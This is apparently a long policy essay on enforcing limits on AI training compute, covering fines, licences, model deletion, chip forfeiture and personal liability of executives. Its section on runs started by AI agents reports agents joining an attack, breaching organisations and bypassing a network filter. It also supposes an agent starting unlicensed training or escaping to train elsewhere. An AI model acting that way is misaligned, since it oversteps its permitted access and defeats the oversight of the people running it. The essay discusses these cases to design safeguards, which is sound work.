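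A fine set as a multiple of the gain follows Becker's formula more closely. American criminal courts can generally fine an offender up to twice the gross gain, which deters if the chance of punishment is above 50 per cent. Courts can also order disgorgement, which makes the offender hand over the profit. According to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026), the Supreme Court held in *Sripetch v. SEC* that disgorgement is measured by the offender's gain, even if no victim can show a financial loss. That would help here, since an illegal training run may have no identifiable victim. But disgorgement alone only puts the company back where it started, so it deters only if punishment is certain.

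The gain is also hard to measure, because an unreleased model has earned nothing, though investors may already value the company at billions more because of it. A drafter could set the maximum fine at the highest of three figures: a multiple of the gain, a share of the corporate group's turnover, and a large fixed sum to cover laboratories that have investors but few sales.

Becker also counted non-monetary rewards as part of the gain. A founder who expects a model to cure cancer, or who fears that a worse person will build it first, may value the run at far more than $5 billion, so raising the fine may not deter them.

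### Companies that cannot pay

Becker observed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the penalty and get the same deterrence with fewer police. With fines, this works only up to the amount the offender can pay.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses that limit. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because a court cannot collect the rest. The paper's corporate example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

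In his model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. If an accident would cause a loss *L*, society is best off when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. A risk-neutral company whose assets, *y*, are smaller than *L* will instead minimise *x + p(x)y*. It will spend too little on care and may take on projects it should avoid.

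An AI laboratory with $2 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster would impose an expected loss of $10 billion on everyone else. Its own expected liability would be only $20 million. Spending $100 million to eliminate the risk would be well worth it for society but would lose the laboratory money.

Fines have the same limit. Suppose a start-up has $1 billion and hopes to make $5 billion from a forbidden run. Even if the state takes both the model and the $1 billion whenever it catches such a company, the run is worth attempting unless the chance of being caught exceeds 83 per cent.

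One remedy Shavell considered is compulsory insurance, which makes a company pay for the risk through its premiums. Insurance can also make the company careless if the insurer cannot observe its precautions. In his example, a utility buys a $1 billion policy and then skimps on staff training. Probably no insurer would cover a trillion-dollar loss, and courts may refuse to enforce a policy that covers deliberate lawbreaking.

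A minimum asset requirement, which Shavell examines in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), may exclude poorer companies that would have been careful. It would do little to enforce a compute limit, because the companies most able to exceed the limit are rich. Making parent companies liable is more useful, since a large company could otherwise conduct the training run through a subsidiary with no assets.

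Shavell's other remedies are criminal penalties, notably prison, and safety regulation that applies before the activity starts. Prison can deter people who are willing to risk their company's money, but he noted that it is expensive for society. For a compute limit, the main safeguards should be prior licensing and physical control of the chips, because both can prevent a catastrophe that nobody could pay for afterwards.

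### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime suggests that governments should put more effort into catching offenders than into lengthening sentences. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

Nagin's later review, *Deterrence*, describes several studies behind this conclusion. Penalties in Florida rise sharply when an offender turns 18, but researchers found almost no drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with at least 25 years in prison, reduced arrests by about 20 per cent among people with two strikes, though the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, a credible threat of even a short jail term was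 very effective at getting people to pay overdue fines. Nagin concluded that making a long sentence longer has little deterrent effect, and possibly none.

These studies are about individuals, and a company with lawyers and a finance department may pay more attention to the size of a penalty. Becker showed that, in theory, the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity only to people who like risk. Founders of AI companies may well like risk, but their lenders and insurers probably don't.

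There is less evidence on companies. Earnhart and Friesen (2023), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied wastewater from American chemical plants. When certainty and severity were both high, both reduced pollution, and certainty was more effective. When both were low, increasing either was counterproductive. A government that rarely inspects data centres might therefore gain nothing from a modest rise in fines.

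Large companies may also face weaker penalties than the statute sets. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an empirical study of American public companies, found that repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* reports that several enforcement agencies have collected well under half of the fines they imposed, and that the US Justice Department collected 4 per cent. These collection rates probably include many bankrupt defendants, so they may not apply to a profitable AI company. If a government does collect only half of what it imposes, it would need to double the fines in the table to collect the intended amount.

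Discounts for self-reporting can also make misconduct more profitable when deterrence is weak, as Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) showed. Suppose the fine for the $5 billion run is $10 billion, with 75 per cent off for self-reporting. The company could finish the run, confess the next day, pay $2.5 billion and keep the other $2.5 billion of its gain, with no risk of a larger fine. A discount should be available only to a company that also gives up the model.

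Nobody has measured how AI developers would respond to criminal penalties. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guessed that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level. He called the figure speculative and said it depended on whether people believed the ban would be enforced.

Because small clusters are harder to find, penalties for hidden runs on them would have to be heavier to deter equally well.

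### Orders, licences and dissolution

Fines come after the event, and a compute limit also needs sanctions that stop a run or prevent the next one.

| Sanction | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction (a court order to stop) | A run in progress | Useless if the run finishes first |
| Daily fine | Delay in filing, or in obeying an order | A rich company may simply pay |
| Suspension or loss of licence | The company's next lawful run | No effect on a company that never applied |
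| Dissolution | All the company's business | Staff and model can move elsewhere |
| Forfeiture of chips | Further training on that hardware | Rented chips belong to someone else |
| Deletion of the model | Use and sale of the model | Hidden copies survive |

An injunction works only if there is time to obtain one. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take a month to reach California's compute threshold, which is long enough for a judge to hear both sides, but only seven hours to pass MIRI's limit. With a limit that low, the regulator would need the power to order an immediate shutdown lasting a few days, with a prompt court hearing to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point, and recommends checking continuously that the hardware stays off.

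Daily fines are best for continuing duties. A fine of $1 million a day, the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would get a company to file a missing document quickly, but would take almost 14 years to add up to a $5 billion gain.

Losing a licence hurts a company only if the company needs it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving companies access to large amounts of compute only if they comply with regulation. If cloud companies and chip sellers had to check a customer's licence before serving it, a company that lost its licence would also lose its suppliers. That could hurt a frontier developer more than a fine. The regulator could also suspend the licence for a month instead of ending the business.

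Dissolution cannot be adjusted in the same way. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up its right to audit public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A prosecutor who has to choose between destroying a major employer and doing nothing may do nothing, which makes punishment less certain. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill would therefore be more credible alongside milder penalties.

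Dissolving an AI company could spread the unlicensed model, because a liquidator normally sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, and the weights might be the most valuable asset. The statute should exclude the weights from the sale and let the state take them first.

### Taking the chips

Forfeiture of the chips removes the means of repeating the offence, and it can be a very large penalty. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s are worth $3 billion. Forfeiture works best against developers that own their hardware. A cloud company that rented out chips without knowing about the offence would have a strong claim to get them back, so the statute should let it recover them once investigators have secured the evidence.

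In the United States, the penalty must also bear some relation to the offence. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in lawfully earned cash without reporting it, and the government sought to keep it all. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate and violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The owner of a $3 billion cluster confiscated over a late declaration could make the same argument. Confiscating a cluster that someone hid to carry out a forbidden run would be much easier to defend.

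### Deleting the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already made companies delete AI models. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models developed with its users' pictures. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without proper parental consent, and paid $1.5 million. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order in 2023 over its use of face recognition in shops.

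These orders show that American law can treat a model as the product of a violation and require a company to give it up, even if the model is useful. But all three were settlements, so they do not show what a court would order if the company resisted. They also concerned improperly used data, whereas an unlicensed developer might have a lawful right to everything in its training set. A compute statute should therefore give courts express power to order deletion.

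Copying is the main practical weakness. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so an employee could take a copy home on a portable drive before the order arrived. Training the model might have needed 100,000 chips, but someone who compressed the copy to half a byte per weight could fit it into the memory of seven H100s, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft would allow in an undeclared cluster.

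An inspector can confirm that a company has wiped a particular disk but cannot prove that no other copy of the model exists. The developer may also have distilled the model into a smaller one, so the deletion order should cover distilled versions too. A named officer should have to list every known copy under oath, and knowingly keeping or receiving a copy after the order should be a separate offence. These rules would make it risky to use a hidden copy commercially, but a copy already published online could not be retrieved.

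Stopping the run early is therefore worth more than deleting its result. If the regulator arrives after the run has finished, it should not erase everything at once, because the prosecution will need the model and the training logs to prove the offence, and the defence may want to test them. It is safer to seize the storage, keep one sealed copy under the court's control and destroy that copy after the last appeal.

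### Running civil and criminal cases together

A government can bring both a civil case and a prosecution over the same training run. The regulator can ask a civil court to stop the run within days, while prosecutors spend months finding out who knew about it. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court accepted such parallel cases if the government acts in good faith and does not bring the civil case only to collect evidence for the prosecution. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), it allowed the government to prosecute bankers who had already accepted civil fines and bans from banking, because those penalties were not criminal punishment.

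Criminal and civil enforcement conflict when a regulator needs to compel answers. A licensing regulator must be able to make a company explain its computing records, but the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. Companies do not have this protection, and under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who holds company records must hand them over even if they incriminate that employee. However, a research chief can still invoke the protection when an auditor asks who approved the training run.

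The government can force a witness to answer by promising immunity, but *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) then bars prosecutors from using the answer or anything derived from it. The European Court of Human Rights applied a comparable rule in *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996). It found the trial of a former Guinness chief executive unfair because prosecutors had relied on answers that he was legally compelled to give government inspectors.

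A compute law should make companies keep detailed logs, so that audits rely more on records than on testimony. The regulator could use compelled answers to stop a run or seek a civil penalty, but should keep them away from the prosecution team. It should also decide early whether it may want to prosecute someone, because an interview given under immunity in the first week could ruin the criminal case a year later.

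### *SEC v. Jarkesy* and fines by agencies

American regulators also face limits on imposing fines themselves. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission violated that right by imposing penalties for fraud through in-house proceedings. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision might call more than 200 statutes into question.

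The Court clarified the rule on 4 June 2026, the day it decided *Sripetch*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had imposed penalties totalling about $196 million on four telephone companies over their handling of customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the FCC's penalty procedure by eight votes to one because the FCC's orders are not binding. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department wins at a new trial, where a jury can decide the facts again. Until then, no interest accrues, and the FCC may not use the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings.

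A compute regulator could copy this system by investigating, publishing its findings and proposing a fine, which some companies would pay to avoid a trial. The statute should expressly state the right to a jury, since *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the Court relied partly on such a provision in the FCC's case. The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress could let an agency bring its own lawsuits. Without that power, the regulator would depend on the Justice Department, which might have other priorities.

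The jury requirement has exceptions, and the one for foreign commerce may help agencies that penalise illegal chip exports. A government could also seek an exception by arguing that a compute limit, unlike securities fraud, has no close equivalent in the old common law. Earlier cases give that argument some support, but the Court insisted in *Jarkesy* that judges apply the exception with care. A drafter should assume that a large fine for domestic training needs a jury, and should not rely on fines for a quick response. Injunctions do not normally require a jury, and suspending a licence probably does not either. The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so *Jarkesy* does not threaten New York's daily charge.

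### From a late form to a hidden run

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant deterrent effect, but combinations of measures consistently deterred offending. Regular inspections with some cooperation or education also seemed to help, though less consistently. This supports a scale on which most violations lead to a correction and a modest penalty, and only the worst lead to prison.

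The amounts below are illustrative, for the company with $20 billion in turnover and a $5 billion gain. In the last two rows, the company also loses the model and any profit from it.

| Conduct | Type of case | Maximum fine | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate form filed late | Civil | $10,000 a day | None |
| Careless failure to meter a run or declare a cluster | Civil | 1% of turnover ($200 million) | Chips switched off until metered and declared |
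| Careful miscount, promptly stopped and reported | Civil | None | Surrender of the weights |
| Negligent overrun | Civil | 5% of turnover ($1 billion) | Deletion; licence suspended |
| Reckless run above the limit | Civil and criminal | Twice the gain ($10 billion) | Deletion; forfeiture of chips; prison |
| Deliberate hidden run | Civil and criminal | Four times the gain ($20 billion) | As above, with longer prison terms; permanent loss of licence; dissolution |

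By Becker's formula, the fine for a reckless run deters if the chance of punishment is above one in three, counting the lost gain. The fine for a hidden run must be larger because hiding the run makes punishment less likely. It deters if the chance is above one in five. A fine of $20 billion might bankrupt this company, and beyond that point only the other measures would add deterrence.

The scale also needs steps within each row. If the penalty were the same for 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP as for 10^26, a company that had just passed a limit of 10^24 would have no reason to stop. The fine should therefore grow with the excess. Lying, or continuing after an order to stop, should move the case to a higher row. A company that files its declaration a week late might owe $70,000, but one that files a false declaration to hide a forbidden run belongs in the last row.

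## Holding executives and staff personally liable

A company cannot go to prison, so the prison terms for reckless and hidden runs can apply only to individuals. Prosecutors also have reason to pursue individuals because a fine large enough to deter the company may barely affect the person who decides to start the run.

### Who bears a company's fine

By Becker's formula, a $10 billion fine with a 50 per cent chance of punishment cancels out a $5 billion gain from a forbidden run. But suppose the chief executive holds options to buy 1 per cent of the company's shares at today's price. If the company escapes punishment, its value rises by $5 billion and her options gain $50 million. If it is fined, its value falls and she doesn't use them. Her expected gain is therefore $25 million, although the shareholders' is zero. A head of training whose bonus depends on beating a rival's model has a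 similar incentive, and may have changed jobs by the time the company pays the fine.

Fining an executive or employee personally works only if the company cannot pay the fine. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff, and a compute law should do the same. Nobody can reimburse a prison term or a ban from the industry. Global Relay, which publishes compliance news, quoted one person's impression that a board "nods off" when it hears about fines on companies but pays attention when directors themselves could be fined or disqualified.

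American and British law offer four main ways to reach an individual.

| Route | Leading law | What prosecutors must prove about the person | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct participation | US accomplice statute | Ordered, encouraged or helped with the crime, and intended it | Same as for the main offender |
| Responsible officer | US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Had the power to prevent or correct the violation and failed to use it | 1 year; 3 for a repeat offence or an intent to defraud |
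| Certification | US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 906 | Signed a certificate knowing that the report was false | 10 years; 20 if wilful |
| Named senior manager: bank failure | UK Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, section 36 | Knew a decision might sink the bank, acted far below the expected standard, and the bank failed as a result | 7 years |
| Named senior manager: information | UK Online Safety Act 2023, section 110 | Failed to take all reasonable steps to stop the company's offence | 2 years for some offences |

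### Taking part in the offence

Prosecutors routinely charge people for direct participation in an offence, and this basis for personal liability is the easiest to justify because it punishes people for what they chose to do. An accomplice must know enough in time to make that choice. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice to armed drug dealing must have known about the gun early enough to walk away. By the same logic, an engineer who discovers that a training run has passed the limit has helped with the offence if they restart it the next morning, but not if they stop work.

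Holding individuals liable is difficult because a large laboratory divides the relevant knowledge among its staff. The chief executive approves a budget, the infrastructure team allocates chips, and the head of training may be the only one who tracks the total compute used. But the budget can still indicate the scale of training. Renting 100,000 H100s for 46 days at $2 an hour each costs about $220 million and, at 40 per cent of full speed, provides 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A chief executive who signed that contract while holding a licence for 10^26 FLOP would have to explain what the extra compute was for.

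### Having the power to prevent it

Under American food and drug law, courts can convict a manager who knew nothing about the violation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a drug distributor that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs, although the jury had not agreed to convict the company. The Court held that having "a responsible share" in the shipment was enough.

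The US Supreme Court explained the rule more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him in 1970 about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse, then found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. Park testified that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates and could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

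The Supreme Court restored Park's conviction by six votes to three after an appeals court had overturned it. Prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. If a manager produces some evidence that compliance was objectively impossible, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent or correct the violation. The Philadelphia letter undermined Park's defence because it showed he already had reason to doubt his system of delegation.

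Justice Stewart objected in dissent that the judge never defined "responsible", and in effect told jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded he was guilty. A compute statute can avoid that problem by listing the powers that make someone responsible, such as authority to approve a training run, stop it or cut off its access to chips.

Responsible officers can be imprisoned as well as fined. Jack and Peter DeCoster, the owner and chief operating officer of an egg producer, pleaded guilty as responsible officers after the company's contaminated eggs made as many as 56,000 Americans ill in 2010, according to the US Department of Justice. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld prison sentences of three months each. It held that the offence did not require them to have known they were breaking the law, according to Justia's summary of the case.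 The US Chamber of Commerce's page on the case records the business lobby's argument that the Constitution forbids prison for a strict-liability offence, and notes that the court relied on findings that the two men had been negligent. The DeCosters' unsuccessful petition to the Supreme Court, published by FDA Law Blog, argued that the doctrine punishes innocent conduct and invites arbitrary enforcement.

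Prosecutors have used the doctrine sparingly. Three executives of the drug maker Purdue pleaded guilty under it in 2007 and avoided prison, while four from the medical device company Synthes were sentenced to between five and nine months in prison in 2011. But according to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*, the FDA's manual no longer makes an executive's knowledge and participation a condition for prosecution.

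If the doctrine applied to a compute limit, executives could no longer avoid liability by not asking how large a training run is. It suits a lesser offence with a maximum sentence of about a year, and *DeCoster* suggests that a statute would be much more likely to survive a court challenge if it required at least negligence before anyone could be imprisoned.

### Signing for the numbers

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 906 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to certify that its financial reports fairly present the company's condition.

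A compute law could require the chief executive and the head of training to sign a quarterly statement listing every large training run and the chip-days it used. Prosecutors would then need to prove that the statement was false and that the signer knew it, but not who gave which order. Courts in Victorian Britain similarly convicted bankers of publishing false information, which Taylor, a historian of corporate fraud, considers easier to prove than recklessness.

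Executives who sign false certifications are not always convicted. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under section 906. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its $2.7 billion fraud and testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. One of the five, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to false certification among other charges and was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Prosecutors have rarely charged the offence since then, and usually alongside fraud.

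Section 906's criminal penalties apply to someone who signs a false certificate but not to someone who refuses to sign. A compute statute should close this gap by also making it an offence to fail to file the certificate.

### Naming the manager in advance

Britain responded to the 2008 financial crisis by making banks decide who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Since 2016, a bank has needed a regulator's approval for each senior manager and has had to set out that person's duties in writing. The regulator can penalise managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2023, it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 after an IT migration locked customers out of their accounts. He had relied on a supplier's assurance of readiness without checking it properly. Under similar rules, a head of training who accepted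 a cloud company's compute count without question might also be penalised.

The UK's Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 made it a crime for a manager to agree to a decision that causes the bank to fail, or to fail to take available steps to stop one. By September 2024, more than eight years after the offence took effect, the Ministry of Justice's *Financial Institutions* (2024) found no recorded prosecution. Doyle's *The Reckless Senior Banker* identifies several obstacles, the first being that prosecutors would have to show that the decision itself caused the failure. Banks also rarely fail. An offence of unlicensed training avoids these problems if it is complete when the training run starts.

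Black and Kershaw, in *Criminalising Bank managers*, hoped the bank offence would make managers pause but doubted that it would deter them for long if nobody ever faced prosecution. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the parliamentary commission that proposed it, told HuffPost UK that it would be a mistake to judge the law by its number of prosecutions. He has a point, because an absence of prosecutions could mean that the offence is a perfect deterrent, but it could also mean that nobody can prove the offence.

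Few investigations of senior managers under the civil side of the banking regime have ended in punishment. The FCA's *Reference Case Number* gives outcomes for 30 such investigations closed from 2022 to 2024, of which two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. The best-known target is Jes Staley, the former head of Barclays, whom the regulator banned and fined £1.8 million, as City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but cut the fine to £1.1 million. Even this civil case was based on a false statement, since Staley's offence was approving a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

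The Online Safety Act 2023 applies the idea to technology companies. Ofcom, the regulator, can require a company to name the senior manager responsible for answering its questions. If the company then commits an offence by failing to answer, the named manager may be guilty too. Managers have a defence if they did not know the company had named them. Officers can also be liable for company offences that result from their consent, connivance or neglect, according to RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act*. Mishcon de Reya, writing while the law was still a bill, put the maximum sentence for some information offences at two years.

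No manager named under the UK's Online Safety Act appears to have been prosecuted. Kingsley Napley (2026) reports that when a file-sharing service ignored an information request, Ofcom fined the company £20,000 in December 2025. Under the Act, a person fined by Ofcom cannot then be prosecuted for the same failure, and once an order restricts access to a service, its named manager cannot be charged with failing to answer an information request. A compute regulator would need both to stop an unlicensed training run and to prosecute those responsible, so drafters of a licensing law should leave out both restrictions.

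### When the company answers for its people

Prosecutors who find a guilty employee may also want to convict the company, and American federal law makes this easy. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company has been liable for a crime that any employee commits in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though managers had told the purchasing agent not to do what he did.

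A court may treat a company as knowing something that no single employee knows. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported him. An appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. If one laboratory team knew the number of chips and another knew how many days the chips had run, a prosecutor could attribute the combined knowledge to the company and argue that it knew the total computation used, but could not use that reasoning to send either team leader to prison.

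Until recently, British prosecutors normally had to prove that a company's "directing mind and will", in practice a board member, had committed the crime. Parliament relaxed this requirement for economic crimes in 2023. Under *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*, a company is guilty if a senior manager commits a listed offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the rule to every offence from 29 June 2026. A new compute offence would therefore apply to British companies without a special clause.

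Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that good compliance is no defence for the company and that, unlike in America, the crime need not benefit it. A company can even be guilty of a crime its own manager committed against it. The rule can also cover conduct entirely abroad, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Red Lion Chambers' *Red Lion Fraud Breakfast Summary Note* (2026) reports a speaker at the event saying that the rule covers acts the manager had no permission to do. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex economic crime, supported the change partly because it wanted companies to prevent offences at source.

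Courts have not yet tested any of this. Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026) found no publicised use of the 2023 rule by February 2026, and Slaughter and May knew of none by May. Prosecutors are also unlikely to pursue a company for an offence that carries only prison. British law largely limits deferred prosecution agreements, which suspend a case in return for fines and reforms, to economic crimes. Unless that law is amended to cover unlicensed training, a prosecutor with evidence of an unlicensed run could only charge the company or do nothing.

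Germany fines companies rather than convicting them of crimes. Authorities can fine a company when one of its managers commits an offence in breach of the company's duties, or neglects supervision that would have prevented an employee's offence. For intentional crimes, the punitive part of the fine is generally capped at €10 million, but authorities can add whatever the company gained. Volkswagen's €1 billion fine over diesel emissions in 2018 consisted of a €5 million penalty and €995 million in gains. By Becker's formula, a fine calculated this way deters a rich developer only if punishment is almost certain, so a German compute law would need its own higher maximum.

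### Who could be charged at a laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory with a licence for 10^26 FLOP rents 100,000 H100s for a training run. On day 20, the head of training sees that the run will pass the limit on day 29 and messages the chief executive, who agrees to continue. An engineer restarts the run after a hardware failure on day 40, and it finishes on day 46 at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Person | Plausible charge | Likely defence | Evidence that could defeat it |
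|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Knowingly or recklessly allowing the run to continue | She relied on the head of training to comply | His message and her reply |
| Board member | Consent or neglect, where the law provides for it | The board approved a budget, not a FLOP count | Board papers that mention the limit or the projection |
| Head of training | Conducting the run with knowledge or recklessness | He thought the licence excluded repeated work | The licence's wording; meter readings |
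| Engineer | Helping the run after it passed the limit | He did not know the limit or the total | Alerts and messages that he read |
| Cloud provider | Knowingly supplying an unlicensed run, or failing to report | It thought the chips were answering customers' queries | Messages with the customer; billing records |

The head of training is the easiest to convict, and his warning is also the best evidence against the chief executive. If he had never sent it, prosecutors might need to rely on responsible-officer liability to convict her. Board members are harder to convict unless someone showed them the projection. A law that made it a crime for them not to ask would need to specify how often they must ask.

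If the engineer knew the run was unlawful, following orders would probably not be a defence. Prosecutors may still do better to grant him immunity and call him as a witness. Press accounts suggest that the Sanders–Casar bill would also spare him prison. The provider's bills would show 4.6 million chip-days, well above the 2.9 million needed to reach 10^26. That would prove the customer had enough computing power to break the law, but not that the account manager knew how the customer used the chips.

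In Britain, the laboratory itself could also be held liable for the actions of its head of training. Government notes quoted by McDermott define a senior manager by role, "irrespective of their title, remuneration, qualifications or employment status". Someone who manages the laboratory's main training runs would very probably count as one, even if the board had told him to stay within the licence.

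### Runs that an AI agent starts

These rules all require a guilty human, which is a problem if software starts the training run. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have already gone beyond their instructions. METR, which investigated July's attack on Hugging Face, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to the Anadolu Agency (July 2026). The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot that month. None of these reports describes an agent starting an unauthorised training run, but an agent with access to a cluster might do so to complete a task.

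If a manager told an AI agent to start an unlicensed training run, the law could treat him much as if he had started it himself. Liability is harder to establish when the agent receives a vague instruction, such as to improve a model's test scores by Friday, and decides by itself to start the run. Prosecutors cannot charge the agent, because it is not a legal person. The company may also avoid liability, because the British rule on corporate liability requires a senior manager to have committed the offence, and the American rule depends on the acts and state of mind of human employees.

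Recklessness might fill part of the gap. An executive who knew about the incidents of 2026 and still gave agents unrestricted access to a training cluster would struggle to claim she saw no risk. But a prosecutor would have to show that she foresaw unlicensed training, not just misbehaviour in general. A more reliable solution is a corporate offence of failing to prevent unlicensed training, modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery. The company would be guilty if any employee or software under its control carried out unlicensed training, unless it proved it had reasonable safeguards. Those could include a cap on chip-days that the agent cannot change and a requirement that a human approve any increase. The law could also require the company to name a manager for every agent that can allocate chips.

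The danger depends on how high the compute limit is. An agent that took control of 1,000 H100s for two weeks, roughly as long as OpenAI took to notice the Hugging Face attack, could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is half of MIRI's proposed limit but 0.5% of California's threshold.

An AI agent might also break into another company's computers and train a model there. The developer that let the agent escape should then be liable for the training run. The company that owns the computers should have a defence if it promptly reports the intrusion.

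### Scapegoats, concealment and recruitment

Critics of personal liability worry that companies will blame a middle manager to protect senior executives, and there is some evidence for this. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) examined federal settlements with companies between 2001 and 2014 and found that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of the cases, and that many of those charged were not senior officers. Naming responsible managers beforehand makes it harder to choose a scapegoat afterwards, provided the named person has real power over the chips and the budget. But it does not protect innocent people from a long investigation. A compliance adviser quoted by City AM warned that drawn-out cases can jeopardise careers without evidence of wrongdoing, and the FCA's 28 closures without action partly support that warning.

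Personal liability could also encourage concealment. If a written warning could help send the chief executive to prison, the head of training may give it orally instead, and an engineer who finds an overrun may delete the log. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies manipulated their accounts less but did more to meet profit targets by changing their operations, such as by cutting research spending. The study cannot show that personal certification caused the shift, since the Act changed many things at once, but it suggests that people who fear one kind of detection may look for another way to cheat. A compute law could address this by requiring meters that staff cannot alter, protecting employees who report overruns, and reducing penalties for managers who stop a run and disclose it.

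The most common complaint about personal liability is that good people will refuse the job. In 2013, Euromoney's *Commission on banking standards makes it harder to recruit new RBS chief* predicted this of the proposed bank offence. Royal Bank of Scotland named a new chief executive within weeks, though he already worked there. Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, American directors' pay rose substantially and their liability insurance premiums more than doubled, but boards grew larger and more independent. Boards also had fewer serving executives, possibly because some decided that the work or the risk was too great.

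A law that threatened every engineer with prison might drive some AI researchers abroad, where they have more options than bank directors do. British experience also supports keeping the list of accountable people short. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the UK government plans to remove the statutory requirement for banks to certify thousands of less senior staff each year, which several firms called a formality, while keeping senior managers accountable. A laboratory might need to name only the chief executive, the head of training and whoever controls the cluster.

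## What export-control enforcement shows

No government has yet applied rules like these to an AI laboratory. The nearest working example is American export control, which requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and punishes people and companies that send them without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

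### How the licensing system works

An exporter has to check what the product is, where it is going and who will use it. In early October 2026, an exporter needed a licence to send a server containing H100s to China but not to Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

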